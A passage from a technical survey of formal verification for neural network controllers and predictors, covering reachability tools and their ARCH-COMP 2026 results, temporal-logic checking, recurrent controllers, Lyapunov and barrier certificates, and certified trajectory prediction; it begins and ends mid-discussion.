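Kochdumper and colleagues keep the link between states and actions by using the same factors for both. On a cruise control problem with a smooth activation function (hyperbolic tangent, or tanh), their method took 2 seconds. Among Taylor-model tools, POLAR took 312 seconds and Verisig 2.0 took 1,512, which Kochdumper and colleagues attribute to fast-growing error intervals. They took the other tools' times from earlier publications, so the hardware differed, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. Their method failed on one small benchmark that POLAR verified in 3 seconds.

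CROWN can also preserve the link between a network's input and its output. It normally bounds a network between two linear functions with different slopes. Shen and Chou force the slopes to be equal, so the result is one linear expression plus an interval, which fits directly into a Taylor model.

The width of the enclosure also depends on the choice of polynomial. A Taylor polynomial is most accurate near the centre of the set and can be very inaccurate towards the edges, while a Chebyshev polynomial spreads its error over the whole range. Xie and Alanwar compare the two on the function 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1. At degree 10, the Taylor enclosure is 30 million times too wide and the Chebyshev enclosure is 1.3 times too wide.

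The advantage is much smaller in closed loops, where other errors dominate. At degree 4, Chebyshev polynomials let Xie and Alanwar handle initial sets at most 1.67 times as wide as Taylor polynomials did. For two oscillating systems, this was still enough to prove the requirement, whereas the Taylor sets diverged at steps 17 and 21 of 100. The method brought no benefit for a ReLU controller. The proofs also cover only a step-by-step approximation of the plant, so a proof about its continuous motion would need further error terms.

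### Computing several steps at once

A verifier can also reduce the error by going back to an earlier set and computing several steps together. Sidrane and Tumova call this a symbolic query, and they call a query that covers one step a concrete query. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes a concrete query that uses mixed-integer programs to bound each state variable after one step. The bounds form a box, which is the starting set for the next query. A two-step query puts two copies of the plant and controller into one program, so it keeps the relationships between state variables that a box after the first step would discard.

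The computation needed grows quickly with the number of steps. If one step needs m yes-or-no variables, n steps need n × m, which gives up to 2^(n × m) cases. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) finds that the complexity of its exact sets grows with the number of unstable neurons, counted over all time steps. The cruise control network has 100 neurons and acts fifty times, so an exact analysis could involve up to 5,000 unstable neurons. To reduce the computation, the paper treats a chosen number of neurons exactly and approximates the rest.

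Sidrane and Tumova's algorithm automatically chooses how many steps to combine. It tries longer and longer queries from the initial set until the next one would exceed the time limit. It then covers the remaining steps in jumps as long as the longest query it completed within the time limit. On four problems with controllers of at most 200 neurons, it reached a similar error to a hand-tuned mixture in 20–70% less time.

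### Splitting the initial set

Splitting the initial set into pieces and following each one separately also tightens the bound. In the example with separate bounds, the centre of each piece halves at every step, but its width grows by a factor of 1.5. With k equal pieces, the bound after ten steps is therefore about ±58/k. Keeping the bound within ±1 takes 58 pieces for ten steps and more than 3,300 for twenty.

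Splitting works much better when the verifier tracks how the action depends on the state. In the two-neuron controller, a single cut at x = 0 makes both neurons stable on each side, so the zonotope calculation becomes exact.

As with a single pass, the number of pieces multiplies with each variable the verifier splits, so cutting each of four variables into 58 parts gives more than 11 million pieces. Tools therefore try to split only where it helps. For instance, *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (2023) decides how to divide the initial set by using the links to the initial state that are preserved through the loop.

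Each piece is a separate problem, so a graphics processor can handle many at once. In one of Shen and Chou's tests, eight pieces reduced the volume of the computed sets by 70%, while the running time rose from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. A robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables benefited less. Splitting into 512 pieces narrowed the computed horizontal range of the arm's tip from 0.84 to 0.74, compared with 0.48 from 100,000 simulated runs. (The simulated range is a lower estimate, since the runs may miss extreme cases.)

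In Shen and Chou's tests, long runs caused more trouble than large numbers of state variables. For six linked quadrotors with 72 state variables, they computed position ranges averaging 1.37 times the simulated ones in about 0.2 seconds, and they reported no splitting. When they followed a single quadrotor with a neural controller for five times as long as in their main tests, the computed sets became infinite in 42% of cases. Splitting the angles reduced this to 24%.

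### What the tools proved in 2026

Four tools competed in ARCH-COMP 2026, which had 12 benchmarks and ran every tool on the same server. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, and immrax uses intervals or polytopes with CROWN. CROWN-Reach combines CROWN bounds for the network with Taylor models for the plant, and JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models. The developers chose settings for each benchmark, and the reported times do not include the time spent choosing them.

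The controllers are far smaller than the largest networks in the single-pass competition. According to Sasaki and colleagues, none has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs.

The table gives the verdicts on a selection of the benchmarks, with times in seconds. A dash means that the tool reported no result.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
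| Cruise control | proved, 3.2 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 0.12 | proved, 0.49 |
| Cart on a spring, ReLU controller | proved, 9.0 | proved, 2.9 | – | proved, 66 |
| Cart on a spring, sigmoid controller | proved, 4.7 | proved, 7.1 | proved, 0.04 | proved, 0.15 |
| Simple car driving to a goal | proved, 8.0 | proved, 10.5 | – | proved, 7.1 |
| Double pendulum, 1-second requirement | undecided | proved, 67 | – | proved, 825 |
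| Double pendulum, 0.4-second requirement | violated, 5.6 | violated, 1.2 | – | violated, 0.4 |
| Airplane | violated, 6.8 | violated, 6.1 | – | violated, 1.9 |
| Quadrotor | proved, 33 | proved, 3,466 | – | undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | undecided | – | – | undecided |

Cruise control is easy partly because every run starts well clear of the limit, so even loose sets can prove the requirement. For this benchmark, immrax used what *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) calls the interconnection-based approach, which considers the effects of the plant and controller separately. In the earlier example, this corresponds to adding effects of size 1 and 0.5 to get 1.5, while the interaction-based approach combines the effects before taking sizes and gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The times for immrax are not directly comparable with the others because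 it models the controller as acting continuously.

Loose sets are less useful on harder plants. When Shen and Chou tested immrax's interval method on a quadrotor, up to 95% of the sets it computed had infinite volume.

The ARCH-COMP quadrotor has 12 state variables, six of which start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. Its controller, which has three hidden layers of 64 neurons, must bring the altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 and keep it there, over a five-second run. CROWN-Reach divided the initial set into 1,024 pieces by splitting the ranges of three variables into eight parts each and a fourth into two. Splitting all six ranges into eight would have produced 262,144 pieces. CORA needed about a hundredth of CROWN-Reach's time. JuliaReach could prove the requirement only when the six variables started within ±0.004, a region with a trillionth of the original volume.

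In these results, the ranking of the tools varies by problem. CORA was fastest on the quadrotor but slowest on cruise control, and it could not decide the one-second double pendulum problem. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both proved the requirement in that problem. JuliaReach used 72 pieces, compared with 225 for CROWN-Reach, but took 12 times as long.

Some benchmarks check less than the original requirement. In an aircraft problem called VerticalCAS, nine networks advise a pilot whether to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The requirement covers every acceleration the pilot might choose, but the organisers let tools assume a fixed rule for choosing it. If the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all prove safety for initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and find violations at 25.5 and 28.5. Under a rule that moves the aircraft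 closer together at each step, CORA and CROWN-Reach prove safety only at 19.5. Each rule is a single strategy, so the proofs do not cover every choice the pilot could make.

No tool verified the cart-pole problem for the full set of initial states. The controller must balance a pole on a moving cart and keep the cart's position, the pole's angle and the pole's angular velocity each within ±0.001 between the eighth and tenth seconds. It acts every 0.02 seconds, so it makes 500 decisions in a run, ten times as many as in cruise control. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high frequency makes the computed sets too loose. CORA proved the requirement after its developers cut each side of the initial set to 40% of its length, which leaves about 2.6% of the volume.

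The docking problem requires speed to be at most 0.2 + 0.002054 × the distance between the two spacecraft. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the lack of a proof to this nonlinear requirement. That can't be the whole explanation, because CORA's reachable set grows explosively regardless of the requirement. The initial margin is also very small, since the limit at the closest starting point is 0.403 and the fastest permitted starting speed is 0.396. Halving the range of starting velocities, as JuliaReach's developers did to get a proof, raises the smallest initial margin from 0.007 to 0.205.

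The 2025 competition used the same 12 benchmarks and the same hardware, and the four tools' verdicts were essentially unchanged in 2026. The main improvement was speed. JuliaReach's developers reworked its Taylor-model libraries, and its time then fell from 232 to 66 seconds on the cart with the ReLU controller and from 40 to 14 minutes on the one-second double pendulum problem.

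## Can full temporal formulas be checked, including those with no time limit?

The tools in ARCH-COMP compute reachable sets and compare them with a safe region or a goal. This is enough to check "keep a safe distance for five seconds", but not a requirement such as "collect the parcel, then deliver it, and stay off the road until the gate opens", which links several conditions at different times. Checking a requirement with no time limit this way would take infinitely many reachable sets. For a large class of systems, verifiers can in principle decide any formula that has a time limit. No algorithm can decide formulas without one for every system, so verifiers use several methods, each of which settles some cases.

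### Unrolling a time limit

If Xⁱ p means that p holds after i steps and ∨ means "or", operators with a limit of k steps unfold as follows:

- "always p for k steps" is p ∧ X p ∧ … ∧ Xᵏ p
- "eventually p within k steps" is p ∨ X p ∨ … ∨ Xᵏ p

The formula "p until q within k steps" becomes k + 1 cases, one for each step at which q could come true, with p holding at every earlier step. Nested operators unfold the same way. For example, "reach the bay within 10 steps and then stay for 10" depends only on the first 20 steps.

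The "or" is harder to check than the "and" because different runs can satisfy different parts of it. Suppose a vehicle starts anywhere between 0 and 1 metre along a track, moves half a metre per step, and has to be between 2 and 2.5 metres within four steps. Every run succeeds at either the third or fourth step. But the reachable set is one metre long at every step and the goal is only half a metre long, so the set never fits inside the goal. A verifier that checks the reachable set of one step at a time therefore can't prove this requirement, even if its sets are exact.

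Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros (2022), in *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives*, accept this limitation. They turn an LTL formula into a finite automaton, a diagram whose states record how much of the task is complete. To prove that the system moves from one automaton state to the next, they must show that at some step the whole reachable set lies in the region that triggers the move. They exclude formulas with "always", because no finite run can complete such a task.

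A verifier can avoid the problem by searching for a single run that misses the goal at every step. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) describes an encoding that supports such searches. It represents the STL margin with inequalities and adds yes-or-no variables to record whether the formula holds at each time.

### Writing the STL margin as a network

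The STL margin consists of minimums and maximums, and a ReLU network can compute both exactly. The minimum of x and y is (x + y)/2 − |x − y|/2, and the maximum is the same with a plus sign. The absolute value takes two ReLUs, as in the first example network above.

Hashemi, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to the Verification of Temporal Logic Properties*, use this to turn a whole formula into a network. To find the minimum of a long list, the network compares values in pairs and keeps the smaller of each, as in a knockout tournament. The invented cruise control run above had 27, 24.2, 18.4, 11, 12 and 16.4 metres to spare. The first round leaves 24.2, 11 and 12, the second leaves 11 and 12, and the third leaves 11, the run's margin. Doubling the length of the run adds only one round.

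Hashemi and colleagues place one copy of the controller and plant for each time step in front of this network, with extra neurons that carry the earlier states forward. Together these form one large network whose input is the initial state and whose output is the STL margin of the run from that state. If a verifier proves that the output is positive for every permitted initial state, the formula holds. This check involves only one pass through a network, so the methods for single passes apply.

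The exact version works only if the plant is linear or is itself a ReLU network. In several of the case studies, Hashemi and colleagues therefore trained a network to imitate the plant, using a million or more simulated steps. The proofs in those case studies apply to the trained network, not to the plant's original equations.

| Requirement | Star-set method | Bounds on the STL margin | Time (s) |
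|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a region between steps 75 and 100 and avoid two others | exact | 0.0150 to 0.0161 | 1,167 |
| Same | approximate | −0.032 to 0.026 | 35 |
| Cruise control: whenever the gap is too small, widen it within 3 steps | exact | 15.9 to 38.5 | 260 |
| Same | approximate | 11.7 to 41.7 | 24 |

In the first task, the true margins are just above zero, so a small over-approximation makes the lower bound negative. The cruise control margins are large enough for the approximate method to succeed.

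The exact method took longer on more complicated formulas. On a small test system, it took 78 seconds to prove that every run visits two regions in order within set time windows, 1,955 seconds for three regions, and 2,369 seconds for four. When Hashemi and colleagues moved the last time window one step later, some runs missed it, and the method found this in 1,023 seconds.

For smooth activations such as tanh, they use a bound on how fast the margin can change as the initial state changes. Suppose the margin is at least 0.5 at every corner of a box and changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. The margin is then positive throughout the box if the box's diagonal is shorter than 0.25. They split any box that fails this test. A problem with two state variables took 90 seconds and three rounds of splitting. For a quadrotor with six state variables, they began with 64 boxes, most of which took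 about 40 minutes each.

### Controllers with memory

The controllers so far choose each action from the current observation alone. A recurrent network also uses a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at each step and carries to the next. Hosseini and colleagues verify closed loops with one or more recurrent controllers against LTL formulas. Their method requires the controllers and the plant to be piecewise linear. Their test problems contain trigonometric functions, which they replace with piecewise-linear approximations, so the results apply to the approximations.

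Under this assumption, bounded LTL is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes with the right answer. Each extra time step adds a copy of the system's variables and constraints, so a formula with a time limit becomes a finite mixed-integer program that can be solved given enough time.

One of their examples is small enough to work by hand. At every step, a network receives two new inputs x1 and x2 between 0 and 1. It computes

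- y1 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- y2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- z = ReLU(y1 − y2 + previous z), starting from z = 0.

The requirement is that z be at most 2 after three steps. With interval bounds, y1 lies in [0, 1] and y2 in [0, 2], so y1 − y2 could be as large as 1. The upper bound on z then rises by 1 at each step, to 1, 2 and 3, so the proof fails.

In fact, z is always 0. If x2 ≥ x1, then y1 − y2 = −2·x1, and otherwise y1 − y2 = −(x1 + x2). Neither is ever positive, so nothing accumulates in z. The mixed-integer program preserves the relationship between y1 and y2, so it proves the requirement.

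Hosseini and colleagues try bound propagation first because it is fast. If that fails, they use the bounds to identify stable neurons and pass the resulting smaller program to a solver. They compared this with two earlier methods on a simulated lunar lander whose controller has two recurrent layers of 32 units. The requirement limits the lander's angle after a given number of steps, and the table gives the range of times for three limits.

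| Steps | 2019 method (s) | 2023 method (s) | Hosseini and colleagues (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 | 6–7 | at most 0.1 |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 | 78–84 | 50–56 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392–2,241 | 396–553 |

The abstract reports an order-of-magnitude improvement over earlier work, but at ten steps the method is 3.5 to 4 times as fast as the 2023 method. The gain is much larger in the first two steps, where bound propagation alone is enough.

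Ten steps is also short, only a fifth of the fifty decisions in the cruise control problem. In another test, with two or four agents moving towards landmarks, verification time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

### Why no algorithm handles every unbounded formula

Hosseini and colleagues prove that checking LTL formulas without time limits is undecidable for these systems, so no algorithm can give the right answer for every closed loop and formula.

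The proof uses the fact that a recurrent network can simulate any computer program if its hidden state has unlimited precision, because the digits can store the program's memory. The formula "eventually the first output exceeds c" can then express "the program eventually halts", which no algorithm can decide for every program.

Removing the controller's memory doesn't solve the problem, because the plant can store the hidden state instead. The controller can include its hidden state in its action, and the plant can return it unchanged in the next observation, so the closed loop behaves exactly as before. Hosseini and colleagues point out an error in an earlier proof for controllers without memory. The proof built a step function from ReLUs, which is impossible because ReLU networks are continuous.

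Undecidability does not prevent a proof about a particular controller. It means that any sound method will sometimes fail to reach a verdict.

### Bounded search, lassos and invariants

Hosseini and colleagues combine three methods for formulas without a time limit.

| Method | Can prove | Can refute |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded search | F p, p U q | G p, p U q |
| Lasso | – | F p, p U q |
| Inductive invariant | G p | F p, p U q |

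Bounded search unrolls the system for k steps. It proves "eventually" if every run reaches the goal within those steps, and disproves "always" if any run enters an unsafe state. It can't prove "always", because a violation could occur after step k.

A lasso is a run that returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal. Both the plant's state and the controller's memory must be the same as before. The run can then repeat the loop forever, so it is a counterexample to "the goal is eventually reached".

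The published algorithm of Hosseini and colleagues tests only whether the sets of goal-avoiding states at two different steps overlap, a weaker condition that can give a wrong answer. If x starts between 0 and 2 and grows by 1 at each step, the first two sets are [0, 2] and [1, 3]. They overlap, but no run repeats a state, and every run eventually reaches 100. A sound test has to require that the matching states at the two steps belong to the same run.

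An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains every initial state and that the system can never leave. If p holds throughout the set, p holds forever. In the recurrent example, "z = 0" is an invariant because if z is 0 now, the next value is ReLU of a number that is never positive, which is 0 again. This one step of reasoning proves that z never exceeds 2, whereas unrolling would need a new calculation for every k.

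The tool can look for an invariant by starting from the initial states and adding reachable states until a step adds nothing new. It can also start from the whole state space and apply the system's dynamics repeatedly until p holds in every remaining state. Either search may never finish, so the tool stops at a chosen depth.

The tests on a simulated cart-pole checked whether the controller keeps the pole balanced and the cart near the centre forever, for four different limits on the pole's angle. A controller with two recurrent layers of 16 units passed all four checks, each within about 12 seconds. A controller with a single layer of 16 units failed all four. For a controller with a single layer of 32 units, the tool proved in 41 seconds that it meets the strictest limit, but ran out of time on two looser ones, even though meeting the strictest limit means meeting those too.

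The pendulum tests checked whether the controller eventually swings the pendulum upright. Bound propagation could not decide any of them. With 20 recurrent units, the checks took between 2,156 and 6,903 seconds, and with two layers of ten units, three of the four checks timed out. The verdicts that rely on lassos can be trusted only if the program uses a stricter test than the printed algorithm does.

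### Certificates

A certificate is a function that assigns a number to every state, chosen so that a condition on a single step implies a property of the whole future. The oldest kind is the Lyapunov function, which control engineers use to prove that a system settles at a target state. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and larger further away. One version of the condition is

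V(next) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(now), for every state, with a fixed κ between 0 and 1.

Applying the inequality t times gives V(after t steps) ≤ (1 − κ)ᵗ · V(start). With κ = 0.25, V falls below 1% of its starting value within 17 steps. Since V is small only near the target, the state must converge to it.

For example, take a closed loop with two state variables, where the next x is 0.5x + 2y and the next y is 0.5y. From (0, 1) the state moves to (2, 0.5), so its distance from the origin first grows from 1 to about 2.06. The squared distance x² + y² is therefore not a Lyapunov function. But V = x² + 12y² is one with κ = 0.25, because

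0.75 · V(now) − V(next) = 0.5 · (x − 2y)²,

which is never negative. This line of algebra covers every starting point and all future time.

With a neural controller, the inequality usually holds only in some region around the target, so the verifier must also prove that runs stay in that region. It can choose a level c such that every state with V ≤ c lies inside the region. V never increases there, so a run that starts with V ≤ c keeps V ≤ c.

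A barrier function proves safety because it is at most zero at every initial state, positive at every unsafe state, and never goes from at most zero to positive in one step. The states where it is at most zero therefore form an inductive invariant.

A ranking function proves that a run eventually reaches a goal. The function is never negative and falls by at least a fixed amount at every step until then, so the run can't avoid the goal forever. In the example where x grows by 1 at each step, 100 − x is a ranking function for reaching 100.

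*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) surveys certificates for richer formulas, with an emphasis on systems that involve chance. The certificates cover recurrence ("infinitely often"), persistence ("eventually forever"), reaching a goal while avoiding danger, and ω-regular properties, a class that includes all of LTL. An automaton that reads infinite runs can express any ω-regular property, and whether a run satisfies the property depends on which automaton states it visits infinitely often. *Control Closure Certificates* (2025) therefore gives conditions for proving that a system visits a set finitely or infinitely often, and combines them into certificates for whole formulas.

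### Training a network to be the certificate

Engineers traditionally design Lyapunov functions by hand, often from the energy of the physical system. Abate describes a method that trains a neural network for the purpose:

1. A learner trains the network to satisfy the certificate's conditions at a finite set of sample states.
2. A verifier searches the whole region for a state at which a condition fails.
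3. If it finds one, that state joins the samples and the training resumes. If it proves that there is none, the certificate is valid.

The learner's mistakes don't affect soundness, which depends only on the verifier. In Abate's account, the verifier is usually a solver for logical formulas over real numbers.

Verification is difficult because the conditions involve the certificate, the controller and the plant together. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), checking that V decreases took less than a second for a pendulum. For a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, it took one to two hours on a CPU and five to eight minutes on a GPU. Some methods, such as CT-BaB, use the verifier's bounds during training so that the final check is more likely to succeed.

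A failed check can also be ambiguous, because a valid certificate may fail if the verifier tests a condition that is stronger than necessary. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for barrier functions built from ReLU networks in continuous time, so a violation proves that the certificate is invalid.

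### Reusing a proof from control theory

Control theorists have already worked out safe strategies for many physical systems, including cars and aircraft. VerSAILLE, a method from *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024), reuses their safety proofs. It starts from a control envelope, a rule specifying which actions are permitted in each state. A proof in a logic for differential equations shows that any controller obeying the envelope is safe forever. VerSAILLE then has to prove only that the network obeys the envelope.

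In the cruise control example, suppose the front car drives at constant speed, the car behind approaches it at a relative speed of 10 metres per second, and full braking reduces that speed by 5 metres per second every second. Braking then uses up 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres of the gap, so the state is safe if the gap is larger than 10 metres.

If the controller decides ten times a second and does not brake, the gap shrinks by 1 metre before the next decision, so the envelope can permit this choice when the gap is above 11 metres. Accelerating at 2 metres per second squared would use up 1.01 metres and raise the braking distance to 10.4 metres, so it requires a gap of more than about 11.4 metres. Every permitted action leads to a state from which full braking still prevents a crash, however long the trip lasts.

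The verifier now has to prove only that the network chooses a permitted action in every state from which braking would still work. This takes a single pass through the network, without computing reachable sets for the plant. But the braking distance depends on the square of the speed, and most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a second tool, Mosaic, which replaces the nonlinear conditions with linear bounds and passes the result to an ordinary verifier. It then checks each apparent counterexample against the original conditions, so the method remains complete for piecewise-linear networks. Their cruise control checks took between 47 and 300 seconds.

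Teuber and colleagues also applied the method to neural networks for vertical collision avoidance between aircraft, assuming that the other aircraft flies level. They checked eight cases, one for each previous instruction to the pilot. In two cases, they proved in about 20 minutes each that the new instructions never lead to a near collision, which they define as less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet vertically. The proofs leave out the "clear of conflict" message. The other six cases are unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples each. In one counterexample, the pilot receives an instruction to climb and then one to descend, and a near collision follows six seconds later. When the other aircraft may climb or descend, the two cases that were safe for level flight also have counterexamples.

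In another test, they trained a network to steer an airship in changing wind. It performed very well on average, but the verifier found it unsafe in large parts of the input space because unlikely gusts could make it fail.

A network that violates the envelope isn't necessarily dangerous, since an envelope can forbid safe actions. The proof still fails, and somebody has to check whether the counterexample leads to an accident, as Teuber and colleagues did for the aircraft.

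*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) also uses logical proof to obtain guarantees without a time limit. According to the paper, automatic tools for closed loops usually cover only a bounded time.

### Is a certificate any easier to find than a proof?

One objection to certificates is that finding a suitable function may be just as hard as following the system through time. Abate accepts that the burden shifts to finding the certificate and calls this the practical crux of the approach.

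The shift is still useful because only the check has to be rigorous. The search can use guesswork, physical intuition or training on samples, and a bad guess only wastes time. In the example with two state variables, the weight of 12 in x² + 12y² is not obvious, but it takes one line to check. The check also covers a single step, so errors do not build up over time as they do in reachable sets. But it has to hold everywhere in a region that the system never leaves, which may include many states that no run from the permitted starting states would visit.

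Network size is a further limitation. Teuber and colleagues wrote in 2024 that comparable work on verification over unlimited time had not handled networks of more than about 30 neurons, while their own largest network had 270.

Some properties also have no certificate of a given kind. *Omega-regular Verification and Control for Distributional Specifications in MDPs* (2025) discusses an earlier certificate for LTL that is guaranteed to exist only for formulas that a deterministic Büchi automaton can express. "Eventually always p" is a standard example of a formula outside this class. *Vector Certificates for ω-regular Specifications* (Oumer, Murali and Zamani, 2026) addresses a related problem, in which no single function of a chosen form, such as a polynomial of fixed degree, satisfies the certificate's conditions. It uses several functions together, which can prove properties that one function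 of the same form cannot.

No such extension can cover every safe system. Suppose every safe system had a certificate in some family that a computer could list and check one by one. The computer could then alternate between checking the next certificate and unrolling the system one more step to look for a violation. One of these searches would eventually succeed, so the computer could decide every "always" requirement for the piecewise-linear systems above, which is impossible.

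Teuber and colleagues report that a different problem limits further case studies with their method. Few of the available neural controllers are safe over unlimited time, so for many of them such safety cannot be proved because it does not hold.

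## What can be guaranteed about a learned predictor?

A car's planning software might use a network that forecasts where a pedestrian will walk over the next five seconds. A guarantee about that network could mean any of the following:

| Claim | Example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast obeys a formula | The forecast path never jumps more than 1 metre between steps | The network |
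| The forecast changes little when past observations change a little | Shifting each observed position by 10 cm moves the forecast by at most 50 cm | The network |
| The real future obeys a formula, given the forecast | The pedestrian stays at least 2 metres from the car | The network and the pedestrian |

A network that always forecasts "the pedestrian stands still" meets the first two requirements perfectly but is useless when the pedestrian walks. Claims about the forecast are mathematical statements about fixed weights, so set propagation can prove them. The weights don't determine what the pedestrian actually does, so a guarantee about the real future has to be statistical.

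### Proving properties of the forecast

If a predictor outputs all its future values in one pass, a verifier can attach Hashemi and colleagues' network for computing the STL margin to the predictor's output and prove that the margin is positive. A similar check for robustness bounds how far each forecast value can move. Methods such as STLnet instead build the STL formula into training.

The simplest predictor of walking assumes constant velocity. Along a line, its forecast for k steps ahead is x_now + k·(x_now − x_prev), which equals (k + 1)·x_now − k·x_prev. If each observation can be wrong by 0.1 metres, the forecast can shift by up to (2k + 1) × 0.1 metres. This is up to 0.3 metres for one step ahead and 2.5 metres for twelve, so a bound on the forecast has to be given for a specific horizon.

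Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023) used star sets to check a network that estimates a battery's charge from the last 30 readings of five signals, including voltage, current and temperature (*Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*). They required the estimate to stay within 5% of the true charge and tested 100 consecutive time windows, with noise levels expressed as percentages of the mean.

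| Signals with noise | Steps with noise | Noise | Windows proved | Average time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | last | 10% | 100 | 0.7 |
| One | all 30 | 10% | 100 | 21 |
| All five | last | 1% | 100 | 0.8 |
| All five | last | 2.5% | 0 | 0.8 |
| All five | all 30 | 1% | 100 | 36 |
| All five | all 30 | 2.5% | 0 | 59 |

The method over-approximates, so the zeros don't show that 2.5% noise breaks the estimate. Noise in all 30 steps gave the same counts as noise in the last step alone, which suggests that the latest reading dominates the output.

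On a second network, which forecasts how long a jet engine will last, Pal and colleagues proved robustness for only 13 of 100 windows at every noise level when the noise affected just the last step. This is probably because the network, as they note, tracked the engine's true remaining life poorly. They centred the permitted range on the true value instead of the noise-free forecast, so a forecast that is outside the range without noise fails the robustness test, even if noise barely changes it.

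The forecast of an engine's remaining life should also never increase, a requirement that can be written as a temporal formula. To check it, Pal and colleagues fitted a straight line to the computed bounds over time and took its downward slope as a guarantee. But a fitted line can slope downward even when some individual forecasts rise. A proof would have to bound the difference between each forecast and the next.

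Tumlin and colleagues report newer results for a different network that estimates remaining life. NNV3 proved 10 of 62 properties, found violations of 47 and left 5 undecided. It took 0.29 seconds per property on average, so verification is quick for a network of this size.

### Long input histories

In recurrent predictors, as in recurrent controllers, approximation errors pass from one step to the next. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, reduce these errors by splitting unstable neurons. Because a split at an early step tightens the bounds at every later step, Lin and Hong rank the neurons by their influence on the output and split the most influential ones, earliest first. They tested the method on classifiers of short sequences.

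Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a common type of recurrent network, are harder to bound because their gates multiply one nonlinear function by another. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) identifies these products as a major burden for verifiers.

Some newer designs are much easier to verify. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) studies layers such as those in Mamba, a network for long sequences. Each memory entry h becomes a·h + u, where a is between 0 and 1 and u comes from the new input. If a = 0.9 and noise can change u by up to 0.1, the uncertainty r in h becomes 0.9r + 0.1 at each step. If r starts at zero, it never exceeds 1, however long the input is. The recurrence therefore adds no error beyond what interval bounds introduce in computing a and u.

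If the layer also rotates its memory, the wrapping effect makes the boxes grow. In one example from Xie and Alanwar, the true memory never exceeds 4.7 times the input noise, but after 30 steps the box extends to about 590 times the noise. Using discs instead of boxes keeps the bound at 4.7 times the noise. Xie and Alanwar also construct an LSTM in which the effect of old noise fades, but the interval bounds still settle at a width of at least 0.94, on a scale from −1 to 1, for any nonzero noise. Their experiments are on text classification, so they don't show how tight the bounds would be for a forecaster.

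### Smoothing a predictor too large to analyse

Many trajectory predictors contain attention layers, which NNV3 does not support. Randomized smoothing does not require analyzing the network's internals. It runs the predictor on many copies of the observed track, each with random noise added, and combines the results. The guarantee applies to this smoothed predictor, not to the original.

*Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2024) combines the forecasts from noisy copies of a track by taking the median of each coordinate. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the track shifts by at most R, the new median lies between the Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ) quantiles of the forecasts from noisy copies of the original track, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For R = 0.1 and σ = 0.2, these are roughly the 31st and 69th percentiles.

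They used R = 0.1 metres for the whole track of nine positions. R is the square root of the summed squared shifts, so an equal shift of every position could be only 3.3 cm. Even so, the worst-case errors are large:

| Smoothed predictor | Final error, clean input (m) | Worst certified final error (m) | Collisions, clean input | Neighbour within the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Pool | 1.23 | 2.00 | 9.0% | 49% |
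| AutoBot | 1.17 | 2.05 | 9.3% | 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.14 | 2.07 | 10.6% | 57% |

The most accurate predictor on clean input has the worst certified error. The method takes under 0.1 seconds per forecast on one graphics card, which is fast enough for a moving car. The theorem applies to exact quantiles, but the published algorithm estimates them from 100 samples without accounting for sampling error.

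*TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines a forecast as safe if its average distance from the pedestrian's true path is at most s. If a fraction p of the noisy copies of an input give safe forecasts, then at least half still do after any shift of the input of up to σ·Φ⁻¹(p). To account for sampling error, the paper replaces p with a lower bound that holds with 99.9% confidence.

For one pedestrian outside a hotel, smoothed versions of two predictors, Trajectron++ and MID, tolerated shifts of 0.73 metres for every s from 2 to 5 metres. This appears to be the largest shift that 1,000 samples can certify at the chosen noise level. AgentFormer and MemoNet received no certificate at s = 2 metres, and at s = 5 metres they were certified for shifts of 0.70 and 0.56 metres respectively. These results cover "all possible predictions", which in practice means at least 99% of each predictor's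 random forecasts. The calculation needs the pedestrian's true path, so it can assess a predictor on recordings but can't run while the car is driving.

### From the forecast to the real future

Conformal prediction uses a predictor's past errors to bound its next one. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, apply it to temporal formulas. The formula must have a time limit, and the method needs K recorded runs that played no part in training the predictor, called calibration runs. For a permitted failure rate δ, it works as follows:

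1. In each calibration run, stop at the chosen time, forecast the rest of the run and compute the STL margin of the forecast.
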